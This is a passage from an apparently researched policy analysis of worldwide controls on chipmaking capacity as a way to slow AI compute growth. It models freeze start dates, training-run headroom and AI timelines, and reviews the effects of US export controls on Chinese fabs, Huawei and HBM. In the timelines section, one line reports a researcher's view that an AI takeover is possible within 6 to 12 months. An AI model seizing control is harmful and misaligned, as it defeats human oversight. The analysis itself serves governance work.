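Chipmaking tools stay in use much longer than the AI chips they make stay at the frontier. Patel's forecast of 700 EUV tools adds new machines to old ones, so it assumes that even those shipped around 2020, when mass production with EUV took off, will still be working in 2030. TSMC's 7 nm lines still accounted for 10% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, six years after Nvidia released the A100. TSMC plans to close two fabs, but one of them, Fab 2, makes wafers half as wide as those used for AI chips.

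Chipmaking tools remain useful long after they are fully depreciated. An analyst on TSMC's April call noted that some equipment for the 3 nm node, which has been in production since late 2022, would be fully depreciated by 2027. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, replied that profit margins on earlier nodes had generally been very high once their equipment was depreciated. TSMC therefore has a strong reason to keep old tools running.

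Even a ban on replacing tools would take a long time to reduce output. If 5% of tools failed each year and nobody replaced them, 86% would still be working after three years. With computing power per wafer growing 1.35-fold a year, about six months of growth would make up for those three years of losses. At 1.1-fold growth, it would take about a year and seven months.

A ban on replacements would be unusual, though, and a rule that allowed them could let capacity grow. According to Patel, the capabilities of EUV tools have more than doubled, especially their speed and the accuracy with which they align layers, while their price is projected to reach $400 million by 2028, up from about $150 million. If half of 275 tools were old and new ones worked twice as fast, replacing the old half would raise total EUV capacity by a third without increasing the number of tools. The replacements would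 take less than two years of ASML's production.

Manufacturers can also upgrade installed tools. Patel said that some upgrades are possible on old EUV tools, and that ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 watts to 1,000, which can expose wafers faster. His estimate of 3.5 tools per gigawatt excludes all such improvements, so it probably understates what the same number of tools could produce later in the decade. Faster lithography would do little to raise a fab's output unless other steps, such as etching, could handle the extra wafers.

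A rule on capacity therefore has to define what it counts. Each of the following would leave different ways to raise AI output.

| What the rule holds constant | What could still raise AI output |
|---|---|
| Number of fabs | More tools in existing buildings, faster tools, newer nodes, better designs, a larger AI share |
| Number of tools | Faster tools, newer nodes, better designs, a larger AI share |
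| Total wafers per month | Newer nodes, better designs, a larger AI share |
| Wafers per month at each node | Better designs, a larger AI share |

A limit on the number of fabs or tools is easier to verify than a limit on wafers, because a building or a 165-ton machine is hard to hide, but it is also weaker. A regulator could allow repairs that restore a tool's original speed and treat any speed beyond that as new capacity, but inspectors would then need detailed records from inside the fabs.

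Purchases of existing fabs raise the same problem. Patel mentioned that Micron, short of space for new memory lines, bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older kinds of chips. The number of fabs in the world stayed the same, but the capacity to make memory for AI grew. The rule would have to specify whether tools moved into such a building count as new.

Restricting spare parts and servicing would be a stricter form of control. An EUV tool makes its light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser, and it relies on mirrors and moving stages accurate to less than a nanometre. Patel said that ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 suppliers, so a chipmaker would struggle to make every replacement part itself. Withholding parts could therefore turn a freeze on capacity into a gradual decline. It would also reduce the supply of chips for phones, cars and other products made on the same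 machines, a serious drawback for a measure aimed at AI. A rule that allowed parts sales would avoid this, but the installed tools could then run for a decade or more.

### Forecasts of chip production

Dean's 2025 forecast used similar factors. He expected packaging and HBM to limit growth in the total area of AI chips to about 1.65-fold a year through 2027, because production lines would double each year but harder manufacturing would offset some of the gain. He forecast that better chips would help bring the world's AI compute to 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, close to Dean's forecast for that date.

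Dean's forecast for logic wafers was less accurate. He estimated that AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 and 3 nm capacity in 2023 and would use no more than about 40% by 2027, so he thought a wafer shortage very unlikely before then. But in November 2025 Wei said that demand for TSMC's advanced chips was about three times what it could make, and by May 2026 CNAS considered logic wafers one of the tightest limits on AI chip supply. Dean had treated 5 and 3 nm lines as one pool and relied on reports that some were running at only 70% of capacity. The newest AI chips were concentrated on the 3 nm lines, which soon had no spare capacity.

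In a much longer forecast, *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone will provide more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative computing capacity by 2034. If the stock kept growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, all those chips running at peak speed could perform only about 5 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034. Skilled workers may well be scarce, but a limit about 200 times higher than the recent trend would reach is little help in comparing a freeze with ordinary growth.

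Dean regards AI's growing share of wafers as a one-time gain. In his LessWrong comments, he guessed that in the decades after AI has taken most of the wafers it can, chip production would grow about 1.3-fold a year and hardware would improve about 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. Production growth would then depend mainly on new fabs, which a freeze would forbid. If production stopped growing entirely, AI output would grow 1.2-fold a year and take almost four years to double. After five years, it would be lower than without the freeze by a factor of 3.7 (1.3⁵). A freeze of the same length that began while AI used only 11% of wafers would have much less effect, because chipmakers could spend the first years shifting wafers from phones and PCs to AI chips.

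## How the date of a capacity control changes its effect on training compute

The compute stock grows so quickly that delaying a freeze until chipmakers have used up the slack in existing fabs would let much more compute accumulate. Even after it comes into force, a rule about fabs takes years to affect a training run.

### From the rule to the first affected model

Epoch AI estimates the lead time for each kind of expansion, from the decision to full operation. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. Adding enough tools to an existing fab to raise its output substantially takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for ASML to deliver. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. That estimate includes time for permits and planning as well as construction, which alone took about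 two and a half years for American fabs between 2010 and 2020.

Recent fabs mostly fit these figures. Intel announced its Fab 52 in Arizona in March 2021 and opened it in October 2025, four and a half years later. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about as long, from May 2020 to the end of 2024. SK Hynix was much faster with M15X, a memory fab in South Korea, opening the first clean room 18 months after it decided to go ahead in April 2024. But M15X extends an existing site, so it is closer to an upgrade than to a new fab. Permits and planning can take far longer than Epoch AI assumes. Micron announced a fab in New York in October 2022, broke ground in January 2026 and expected the first output around 2030.

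The lead time for data centres adds little to the delay, because companies will finish the ones they have already begun whether or not new chips arrive. If chips ran short, half-empty data centres would give owners the space and power to keep old chips running. Epoch AI's estimate may also overstate how long the most determined builders need. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

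How soon a rule affects training therefore depends mainly on which step of fab expansion it forbids. The last column of the table below adds the nine to fourteen months between making a logic die and finishing a model trained on it.

| What the rule forbids | Production falls below its previous path after | First affected model finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Installing any more tools | 6–12 months | 1.3–2.2 years |
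| Ordering any more tools | About 2 years | 2.8–3.2 years |
| Starting new fabs | 4–5 years | 4.8–6.2 years |

The first row assumes that tools already in place can finish ramping up. The third row gives an optimistic estimate of the rule's effect, because chipmakers could keep adding tools to existing buildings the whole time.

### What the delay costs

Upgrading a fab takes two years, and building a new one takes at least four. According to Epoch AI, the stock has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow 11-fold in two years and 119-fold in four. At 2.25-fold a year, it would grow 5-fold in two years and 26-fold in four. Recent growth has been between these two rates. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew 2.6-fold over the latest year.

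Neither rate is likely to last for many years. A compute forecast for the scenario *Europe 2031*, which draws heavily on Dean's forecast, measures AI computing by data-centre power capacity. In that forecast, growth slows from 2.2-fold a year in 2026 to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV tools. Capacity would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031.

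Epoch AI expected lead times to slow growth, because investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. It estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to 2035. The leading companies show little sign of this yet. When Epoch AI wrote, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Both companies may have been taking a larger share of the world's chips, though, so their growth is weaker evidence about the world total.

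### Starting in 2027, 2029 or 2031

To compare start dates, suppose that chipmakers produce 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that the stock is 50 million at the start of 2027. Without a capacity control, production grows 2.5-fold in 2027, doubles in each of the next two years and grows 1.6-fold a year after that. A tenth of the stock retires each year. The stock then reaches about 1.1 billion at the start of 2031, roughly what 370 gigawatts would supply if computing power per watt kept improving 1.34-fold a year.

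Each rule starts on 1 January. If it stops all tool installation, production stays on its old path for one more year. If it exempts fabs under construction and the tools to fill them, production stays on that path for three years, about the time a fab takes after breaking ground. In both cases, production then grows only 1.2-fold a year, through better chips.

| Rule starts | Fabs under construction | Production growth slows | Stock at that time | Stock at start of 2035 | Share of stock without a rule |
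|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Not exempt | 2028 | 130 million | 1.1 billion | 14% |
| 2027 | Exempt | 2030 | 590 million | 2.9 billion | 36% |
| 2029 | Not exempt | 2030 | 590 million | 2.9 billion | 36% |
| 2029 | Exempt | 2032 | 1.8 billion | 4.7 billion | 60% |
| 2031 | Not exempt | 2032 | 1.8 billion | 4.7 billion | 60% |
| 2031 | Exempt | 2034 | 4.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 89% |

On these assumptions, exempting unfinished fabs has the same effect as starting a strict rule two years later. Delaying the strict rule from 2027 to 2029 raises the 2035 stock 2.6-fold, while delaying it another two years raises the stock only 1.6-fold, because growth is slower by then. Chipmakers could offset some of the effect of an early rule by shifting capacity in existing fabs to AI chips. If they responded to the strict 2027 rule by raising AI's share of wafers from 35% to 50%, the 2035 stock would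 be about 20% of what it would be without a rule, rather than 14%.

The case for exempting half-finished fabs is mostly political. Chipmakers will have spent billions of dollars on them, often with public subsidies, and governments would find it hard to make companies abandon them. Those fabs would also supply chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. Letting a new fab open on condition that it makes no AI chips would achieve little unless the rule also limited AI chips' share of production at other fabs, because every phone processor made in the new fab would free space for AI chips in an old one.

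### Orders placed before the deadline

A worldwide control would take time to negotiate, so chipmakers would know about it in advance. A chipmaker that expects to lose the right to install tools in two years has good reason to buy more of them now, as Chinese chipmakers did ahead of export controls. ASML's output limits how many extra EUV tools anyone can hoard, but by Dylan Patel's figures, it would make about 165 in 2027 and 2028 combined, compared with roughly 345 installed by the end of 2026. Two years' notice would therefore let the installed number grow by almost half, even if ASML didn't increase its planned output. Makers of etching and deposition tools might be able to expand faster than ASML.

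AI companies would want to stockpile chips as well. They could not buy more than the factories can make, and the *Europe 2031* forecast describes the supply chain as already close to maximum capacity. But they could outbid phone makers for wafers and memory, so the announcement itself would speed up the shift to AI.

An exemption for fabs under construction also encourages chipmakers to start building before the deadline. A building costs much less than the tools inside it, so a chipmaker could lay foundations for several fabs and decide later which to equip. One remedy is to set the cut-off at the announcement date. Another is to exempt only tools already ordered for a named site, although this would reward companies that anticipated the control and ordered early.

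The threat of a control could also discourage very long projects. A new fab produces nothing for four or five years and then needs years of sales to repay its cost. Investors might not fund one if they thought a government might forbid its tools before it opened. A vague threat could therefore reduce the number of new fabs started while increasing orders for tools, which chipmakers can use sooner.

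### Larger training runs from the same stock

The largest training run can keep growing for some time after the stock stops growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
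| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million then in operation. If chips take two quarters to install, only 12 million were running, and the share was about half.

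The rest is in use, but a leading developer can obtain much of it. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a few contracts can shift a large amount of compute. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so it could also give DeepMind more of its own chips. In 2026 Anthropic gained compute for its models from existing chips by agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from a direct competitor. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year.

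A developer can also give more of its compute to one run. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D in 2025. Final training runs took up less than half of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and the same was true of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI's share was similar in 2025, all its final runs together used less than a quarter of its compute.

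A rough calculation gives the room left at the end of 2026. OpenAI used about 100,000 GB200s for GPT-6 Astra, equal to 250,000 H100s at peak speed; suppose the run lasted four months. Epoch AI expected the company's compute to quadruple again in 2026, which would bring it to 7 million H100-equivalents. The operating stock, 16 million a year earlier, would be about 45 million after growing 2.6- to 3-fold. OpenAI could then enlarge its biggest run in three ways:

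- Using half its chips for the run would make it 14 times larger.
- Raising its share of the world's compute from about 16% to 40% would add a factor of 2.6.
- Training for nine months instead of four would add a factor of 2.25.

Multiplied together, these factors allow a training run about 80 times larger without any new chips. That is enough for 2.7 years of growth at the historical rate of fivefold a year.

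This is close to an upper limit. Half of 18 million H100-equivalents would not fit in any existing data centre, so the developer would have to train across many sites, which nobody has shown to work at this scale. SpaceXAI's plan to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents gives a more cautious figure. A nine-month run that filled it would be about 13 times the size of the assumed GPT-6 Astra run, enough for a little over a year and a half of fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI's 2025 article on lead times similarly estimated that developers would sustain that rate for one to two years by giving a larger share of their compute to training.

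Money would also limit such a shift. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, when it had $4.5 billion in revenue and about $9.7 billion in total expenses, according to Epoch AI. A company in that position cannot take chips away from its customers for long unless investors replace the lost revenue. It would also hesitate to stop most of its experiments, because it learns from them what to put into the large run.

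A developer may not need such a large run, however. Anthropic gave 10²⁶ operations as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models, and backslashN notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Running at a quarter of peak speed, 45 million H100-equivalents could perform more than 2,000 training runs of that size in four months. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the company said only "most".

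The room for larger runs will probably shrink over time even without a control. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach the economic limit of about nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029, and leading developers are already gaining a larger share of the world's compute. If runs last nine months by 2029 and the leader holds 30% of the stock, the same calculation gives only a 19-fold increase. A late control would therefore constrain the largest runs sooner after it took effect, though at a much higher level of compute.

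### When decisive AI might arrive

Whether these delays are too long depends on when AI systems become capable enough that slowing them would matter most. Forecasters disagree about that date by more than 20 years.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By then, roughly, a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

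The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 about another milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century.

A superhuman AI researcher could exist years before AI masters every office job, so the dates 2027 and 2050 do not contradict each other. But AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks should also pass nearly all of the panel's test. The two groups disagree about that milestone, and differences in wording cannot explain much of the gap.

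Both groups have made errors, in opposite directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most and AI experts had underestimated it less. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Neither check covers forecasts made decades ahead, but together they make a date between 2027 and 2047 look more plausible than either end of that range.

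The update to 2027 also depends heavily on one source. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4%. Their model may have been badly wrong, as they conclude, or METR's estimate may be too high. A simpler extrapolation, based on how much staff say AI helps them, gives mid-2028.

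Others have also moved their forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

### Dates for which a control is too late

The model used for the start dates can also give how long each rule would delay decisive AI. Suppose decisive AI requires a certain compute stock, and without a rule the world would reach that stock at the start of the year in the first column. The other columns give the number of years each rule would add.

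| Date without a rule | 2027, not exempt | 2027, exempt; or 2029, not exempt | 2029, exempt; or 2031, not exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2031 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2033 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 2035 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

If decisive AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, all of these rules are too late. Even the strict rule of January 2027 would not slow production until 2028, and the first affected models would finish training in late 2028 or early 2029. If decisive AI arrives around 2030, that rule could still matter, but an exemption would remove nearly all of its effect. The delays become long only if the world would otherwise reach the required stock in the early 2030s or later.

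Better algorithms would shorten these delays. If the required stock halved every year, the strict 2027 rule would postpone a 2033 arrival by 1.6 years instead of 7.1. But scarcer compute would allow fewer of the experiments that improve algorithms, so the true delay might be between those two figures. The delays would also be shorter if decisive AI depended on one very large training run, since developers could enlarge that run using the existing stock. The delays would be closer to the table's figures if decisive AI depended on running vast numbers of AI researchers and experiments at once.

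For the earliest dates, a limit on how developers use their existing chips could take effect sooner than a capacity control. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to an independent audit, and shift much of it from improving AI capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The estimate is rough and depends on companies complying almost at once. They think a year would most likely not be enough, and want governments to use it to put longer-lasting rules in place. A strict capacity control adopted at the same time as the cap would begin to slow chip production about when that year ran out.

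If the panel's medians are right, any of these rules has time to work, but the start date still matters. A strict rule that starts in 2029 leaves yearly production 2.8 times higher than one that starts in 2027, and that ratio holds for as long as production grows at the same rate under both. To affect AI in the late 2040s, though, the control would have to last about 20 years, which is long enough for a country outside the agreement to build its own fabs and tools.

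## What export controls on chipmaking tools have done in China

China has been building up its chip industry under a partial capacity control since October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to the country. This is the closest thing to a real test of a capacity control, but it differs from a worldwide limit in ways that affect the result. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea kept expanding, so Chinese companies could import, smuggle or rent AI chips that they could not make. They could also buy tools from countries whose rules came later or were looser. A worldwide limit would close both routes. It would also bind companies that already own the best tools, whereas China has no EUV tools from ASML because the Dutch government has withheld an export licence since 2019.

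### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Without EUV, Chinese fabs depend on the previous generation of lithography, which uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The best DUV machines, called immersion tools, shine the light through a film of water to print finer lines. A fab can make 7 nm chips with them by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. This technique, called multi-patterning, takes longer, and each extra exposure can introduce errors.

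| In force | Government | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | American tools and staff for Chinese fabs making logic at 16/14 nm or below, or advanced memory |
| July 2023 | Japan | Export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's newer immersion tools |
| November 2023 | United States | More kinds of tool, and some older immersion tools bound for advanced Chinese fabs |
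| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for those older immersion tools |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more kinds of tool, HBM, and 140 more listed companies and sites |

The 2022 rule also required American citizens and residents to get a licence to install or repair machines at the fabs it covered, but the foreign staff of foreign toolmakers could often continue this work.

The controls ban only the most advanced tools throughout China. Many other restrictions apply only to listed companies. American Compass, a think tank that wants stricter limits, argues in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* that these restrictions make sales harder more than they prevent them. It cites a congressional investigation that found officials had approved most applications to sell tools even to listed companies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues reported in *Huawei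 Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) that ASML's NXT:1980 immersion tools, which can make 7 nm logic, were still allowed into China, and that some could even go to certain sites of SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker.

In December 2026 Congress was close to tightening these rules. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls with America's before Washington acted alone. It targets immersion tools and support for machines already delivered, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a version of the Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), said this version was softer than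 the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

The Dutch government objects to the Act's reach beyond American borders. Its trade minister told parliament in November that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and that the EU might consider countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A capacity control that relies on a few supplier countries can therefore lose support even among allies.

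### Buying before the deadline

China's purchases of chipmaking tools rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. They grew by about 75% while the United States imposed three rounds of controls. Much of this equipment went to fabs making older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly did not restrict, so the total overstates stockpiling for AI.

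But the delays between countries' rules encouraged stockpiling. Japan's rule took effect nine months after the first American one, and the Dutch rule almost eleven months after. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies rushing to order years' worth of tools during such delays, while American suppliers lost the business. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, bought almost no tools in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on them in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, bought years of supplies in 2024 because it expected to be added to the American list of restricted companies, but it had still not been listed in September 2025.

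China accounted for 70% of ASML's DUV sales in 2024, according to the investigation that American Compass cites. Its share of ASML's total revenue was about a third in 2025, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian agency Sputnik, and ASML expects about 20% for 2026. AI had greatly increased ASML's sales elsewhere, so China's share could fall even if Chinese fabs kept expanding. ASML's chief executive said in October 2026 that Chinese demand remained strong and that fab construction would support it in 2027 and beyond.

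The clearest case of stockpiling involved high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and Epoch AI values that month's shipments at about $1.4 billion. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so the month's shipments were enough for 875,000 of these chips, more than all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. Including earlier purchases and stacks from other suppliers, China had about 13 million stacks.

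The four weeks between announcement and enforcement delayed much of the rule's effect by more than a year. Buyers also had time to prepare because the media had reported on the coming controls for months. Memory is far easier to hoard than chipmaking tools because memory stacks are small and need no installation.

### What SMIC makes with older tools

The controls did not stop SMIC from expanding. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and forecast growth of a third a year, to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the 2025 rate, SMIC could process 540,000 wafers a year, equal to about 16% of the world's yearly output at 3 to 5 nm for chips of all kinds, and more than the four largest American designers of AI chips used in 2025. Huawei was also building its own fabs, which would add to China's capacity.

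But a Chinese wafer gives much less computing power. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 and found that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's N6, an older process in the 7 nm family, but not its maturity or cost. SMIC needed far more multi-patterning to reach that density. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20% denser and the company to remain at a 5 nm-class density or worse until at least the end of the decade.

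Estimates of yield, the proportion of dies that work, are unreliable. When SMIC's earlier N+2 process appeared, SemiAnalysis judged it a true 7 nm process with good yields. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues were calling SMIC's 7 nm yields poor, especially for large dies. American Compass cites industry experts' estimates of 30–50%, compared with more than 90% for manufacturers in allied countries, but says reliable figures are hard to find.

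Low yields have probably changed how Huawei designs its chips. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. When defects fall evenly across a wafer, yield drops exponentially as dies get larger, so if 40% of the larger dies worked, about 58% of the smaller ones would. After allowing for the wafer's edges, SMIC would get roughly 50% more working silicon from each wafer. But smaller dies make the chip less powerful. At 8 bits, the 950 performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

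Even so, a shortage of logic wafers did not limit the number of AI chips Huawei made in 2025, which was about 800,000. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. At a 40% yield, 32 of them work, enough for 16 chips with two dies each. SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month could therefore have supplied 8.6 million 910Cs a year, or 4.3 million at half that yield.

### Huawei's output and its foreign parts

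Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. For 2025, the US Department of Commerce estimated only 200,000, and McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used 400,000 as his middle case.

Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence of what Chinese fabs could produce on their own under the tool controls, because Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of a separate American rule. All the chips it shipped in those two years would have needed at most 2.5 million dies, before packaging losses. Some of those dies came from SMIC, but TSMC's could have covered nearly all of the output in both years.

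The figures for 2026 are more informative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and breaks the total down by the memory they use. The last column below combines that breakdown with the chips' peak speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
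| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory account for 43% of the computing power in the table, and chips with Chinese HBM for only 14%. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, so the 43% figure could be far too high or too low.

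In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026. They calculated that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Their forecast of total production was too low mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that does not need HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei sells it for the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's text and memory speed matters less. A control on one component can therefore reduce the quality of the chips produced as well as their number.

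Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had used only Chinese HBM and no substitutes, its output would have been about half a percent of Nvidia's.

### Separating the controls

Tool controls explain only part of this gap. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM for all its logic dies, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. Five million 910Cs would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. On these figures, the memory shortage reduced Huawei's output by a factor of about 17, while weaker chips and a smaller supply of logic account for the remaining factor of six in the gap.

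China's memory shortage comes mostly from the ban on importing HBM, which is a component control, and from CXMT's late start. Tool controls slow CXMT down, but in 2025 it could still buy leading Japanese equipment for making the vertical connections through stacked memory dies. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, which supports this reading. The tool controls have done more to limit the quality of each Chinese chip, by keeping SMIC at older nodes.

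Chips made abroad make up for part of what China cannot produce. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. It attributes the difference to US-approved sales of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and to smuggling, chips made abroad for Chinese front companies, and Chinese companies' use of foreign clouds. The White House has said that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on Nvidia GB300s rented in Thailand.

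The institute overstates the effect of the tool controls by crediting them with the whole lead in production. Nvidia and TSMC were far ahead before October 2022, and the ban on HBM and the limits on foreign fabs also held down Chinese production. The institute's figure for access is better evidence of how much a tool control achieves when chips can still enter China.

Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in a year. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these sales would equal 3 million H100s, or 3.4 times Huawei's output in 2026. Approving or stopping such sales would change China's compute far sooner than a decision about chipmaking tools would.

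If foreign chips stopped arriving, domestic chips would gradually come to make up most of China's stock. Suppose China had 2 million H100-equivalents in foreign chips and 1.5 million in its own, made a million more each year and retired a tenth of its total stock annually. The domestic share would rise from 43% to 77% in four years. Controls on chipmaking tools therefore matter more when the controls on chips work well. Rented chips are different because they are outside China and a supplier can cut off access at once. The December 2026 defence bill would require a licence for remote access to AI chips.

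### Chinese memory and Chinese tools

CXMT is expanding HBM production quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Yields should improve too. In 2026, Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, but the ratio falls to 11 in 2028.

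For now, the shortage continues. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up, even as it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In early December, it asked prospective 960DT customers to supply their own HBM (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom HBM design in February 2027 with an interface twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard, but a research design is still a long way from volume production.

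Progress on lithography is slower. Patel said in early 2026 that all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity used ASML's DUV tools. He is confident that China will make DUV tools without foreign parts by 2030. He guessed that it might make about 100 a year by then, but called the number "a shot in the dark". ASML already makes hundreds a year. Patel also expects China to have working EUV tools by 2030, but not in large numbers. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working EUV machine to mass production.

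Huawei has also looked for ways to fit more transistors in the same area without better lithography. Its LogicFolding technique does this by stacking two or more layers of logic. According to Fortune (2026), Huawei plans to use it to make 1.4 nm chips by 2031, but these would match a 1.4 nm process only in density, since the transistors themselves would still be of the 5–7 nm class. Epoch AI expects the first AI chip with LogicFolding in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chips.

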